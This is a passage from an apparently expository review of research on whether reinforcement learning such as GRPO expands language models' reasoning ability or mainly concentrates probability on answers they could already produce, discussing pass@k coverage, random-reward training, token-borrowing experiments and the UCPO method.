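They also compared six algorithms in the same code, including ReMax, RLOO and GRPO, by the gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the starting model's pass@256. The gap ranged from 42.6 points for RLOO to 43.9 for GRPO, so the choice of baseline made little difference to how close the trained model's one-try accuracy came to the starting model's pass@256. Training on responses from a stronger model, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve above the starting model's. This fits the sampling argument, since a teacher can supply responses that the student would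 almost never write.

### What large-k coverage measures

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand for the hardest AIME problems that the starting model solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of six had at least one valid derivation. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

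Comparing models of different sizes raises a harder objection to treating coverage at large $k$ as a pure measure of ability. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, found that a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model in coverage at $k = 32$ and the 14-billion-parameter model at around $k = 200$. By that measure, the smallest of the three would be the most able. Coverage also rewards variety, and a model can lose variety while it becomes better at reasoning.

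### Rewards that carry no information

The closest modern counterpart to the constant-reward test is training with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on several rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards and by 29.1 with correct ones. An early version of the paper also reports gains of 13.8 points from rewarding only the answer format and 24.1 from rewarding wrong answers.

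Unlike constant rewards, random rewards vary within a group, so the advantages aren't zero. But because the rewards are unrelated to the responses, the expected gradient is zero as long as the policy hasn't changed since sampling. The paper attributes the gains to PPO's clipping, which takes effect in later updates on the same batch and can amplify habits that were already common. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the policy's entropy.

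The gains depend heavily on the starting model and don't appear consistently in other model families. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains in Qwen2.5-Math to memorized answers that such training helps the model retrieve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) took checkpoints from throughout OLMo-2's pretraining and tested them on synthetic arithmetic problems. Early checkpoints barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, but random rewards led to high accuracy only in some runs that started from checkpoints near the end of pretraining.

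Part of the gain may also come from low starting scores. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations of the same models and found discrepancies. If a model starts with a low score because it formats its answers badly, any training that fixes the format will raise the score, even if the model's reasoning doesn't improve. The 13.8-point gain from a format reward is consistent with this.

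Random rewards can therefore bring out abilities that a particular model already has, but correct rewards may do more than that. Similarly, Choshen and colleagues' result didn't hold once the translation model had something to learn.

### Longer training

Supporters of reinforcement learning reply that short runs don't show all it can do. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on a mixture of tasks, periodically replacing the reference model in the KL penalty. The model's scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains are large for such a small model, but they don't establish whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

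*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence that training both concentrates probability and adds ability. It examined 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using greedy decoding, got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct, so most of these problems were near misses. In another experiment, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% on a lenient score that formatting should barely affect. The paper calls this a modest gain in reasoning. Most of the changes it measured inside the network had happened in the first 50 steps, when the model was mainly learning the answer format.

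*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can teach a model to solve problems it could not solve at the start. It points out that the problems most in need of new reasoning also supply no learning signal. A model can get around this by first learning common steps on easier problems, as in the ten-step example.

### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

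In the most detailed recent test, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. They then tried to reproduce the resulting improvement on 120 AIME problems by changing only how the base model generates text.

They first tried to make the untrained model more peaked with their method, power sampling, which aims to draw responses in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so that likely responses become much more likely. On MATH-500 it recovered 18% of the improvement from training. On AIME it did no better overall than greedy decoding, although long responses also made the sampler less reliable. These results are evidence against peakedness as the main cause of the improvement. They don't contradict Yue and colleagues, because power sampling favors responses that were already likely rather than the correct ones that a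 reward favors.

Another experiment let the untrained model write the response but used the trained model's most probable token wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90% of the gain in pass@1. Using the untrained model's own top token at those positions was much less effective. Starting every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Forcing "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy from 10% to under 5%, so the trained model's self-checking helps only in the right places.

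The next table shows pass@k in a larger run.

| Model | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ | $k=64$ | $k=256$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.3 | 20.8 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained with GRPO | 19.8 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Untrained, with borrowed tokens | 19.0 | 29.7 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

One attempt by the trained model solves about as many problems as four by the untrained model, but this advantage is gone at 256 attempts. At that point, the trained model with 8 billion parameters solved 66.8% of the problems, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 68.3%. These results support the view that training concentrates probability. But the mixture of the two models solved 6.1 percentage points more of the problems than the trained model at $k = 256$, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 11.0. The trained model's choices are therefore useful on problems that its own samples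 don't cover. The mixture also solved 5.9 points more than the untrained model, but the confidence interval for that difference includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that training added problems the untrained model couldn't solve.

The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. In 16 responses to a problem, the untrained model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the mixture 9.7 and the trained model 3.2.

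### Why one correct solution crowds out the others

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, trace the loss of variety to the objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, the expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses. A policy therefore scores 1 whether it always gives the same correct solution or divides its probability equally among ten. GRPO gives every correct response in a group the same advantage, so it favors neither policy.

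However, the path of training favors the correct response that starts out more likely. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and one wrong response with 60%, each with its own raw score in a softmax. The gradient for a correct response's score is its probability times the remaining failure rate, so the more likely response's score rises faster. If we follow the exact gradient until the policy is right 99% of the time, the probabilities become 95%, 4% and 1%. The ratio between the two correct responses has then grown from 3 to 24. A valid baseline doesn't change this path, because it doesn't change the expected gradient. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes only how fast the policy moves along the path.

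Sampling noise makes the concentration worse. Even if two correct responses start out equally likely, one will come up more often by chance, gain probability and then come up more often still. Once a solution's probability falls well below $1/K$, most groups don't contain it and it is unlikely to recover.

Lochab and colleagues' remedy, UCPO, keeps the total advantage of a group's correct responses the same but gives more of it to the less likely ones. If $n$ responses are correct, response $i$ receives the share

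$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\, \frac{1/\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j 1/\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}$$

With $\tau = 0$, the shares are equal, as in GRPO. With $\tau = 0.5$ and two correct responses, one three times as likely as the other, the more likely response gets 37.5% and the less likely one gets 62.5%. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
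|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

Coverage improved by 3.5 to 4.8 points. This reduced one-try accuracy by 2 points for the smallest model and by almost nothing for the larger two. The largest single gain, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems.

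UCPO can only redistribute credit among correct responses that the policy has sampled. Xu and colleagues instead have a smaller model from the same family write most of the responses that the larger one learns from early in training, and the larger model gradually takes over. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the smaller one, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 points higher on AIME 2024. Raising the temperature helped much less. Xu and colleagues argue that adding randomness at every token makes long solutions incoherent, while a different model follows its own approach consistently.

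### From translation to current reasoning models

The translation critique's argument about sampling applies best to GRPO, which also has to sample a good response before it can reinforce it. The pass@k results fit this argument. The critique's claim that the reward hardly matters applies poorly, because a group baseline cancels a constant reward completely and random rewards work only for some starting models. Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain experiment is also a better guide to reasoning than their same-domain test, since pretrained models still have much to gain from correct feedback. GRPO nearly doubled one-try accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, whereas the disputed translation gain was 0.4 BLEU.

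The simulated result that low-ranked tokens hardly rise, even after a million steps, is even harder to apply to training on mathematics problems. The simulation assumed one correct token per context and no learning shared between contexts. A mathematics problem usually has many correct solutions, an answer check accepts them however they are worded, and practice on one problem can help with another. Stronger starting models also solve many more problems at least once in a group of 16 or 64 samples, so training has more successes to reinforce.

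The newer results also have limits. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' comparison had 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 460 with responses of at most 8,192 tokens. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a far larger model, for more than 20 times as many steps. A small model needed four attempts to match the one-try accuracy it reached after a short training run, but we can't infer from this how many attempts R1-Zero's starting model would have needed to match R1-Zero's one-try accuracy.
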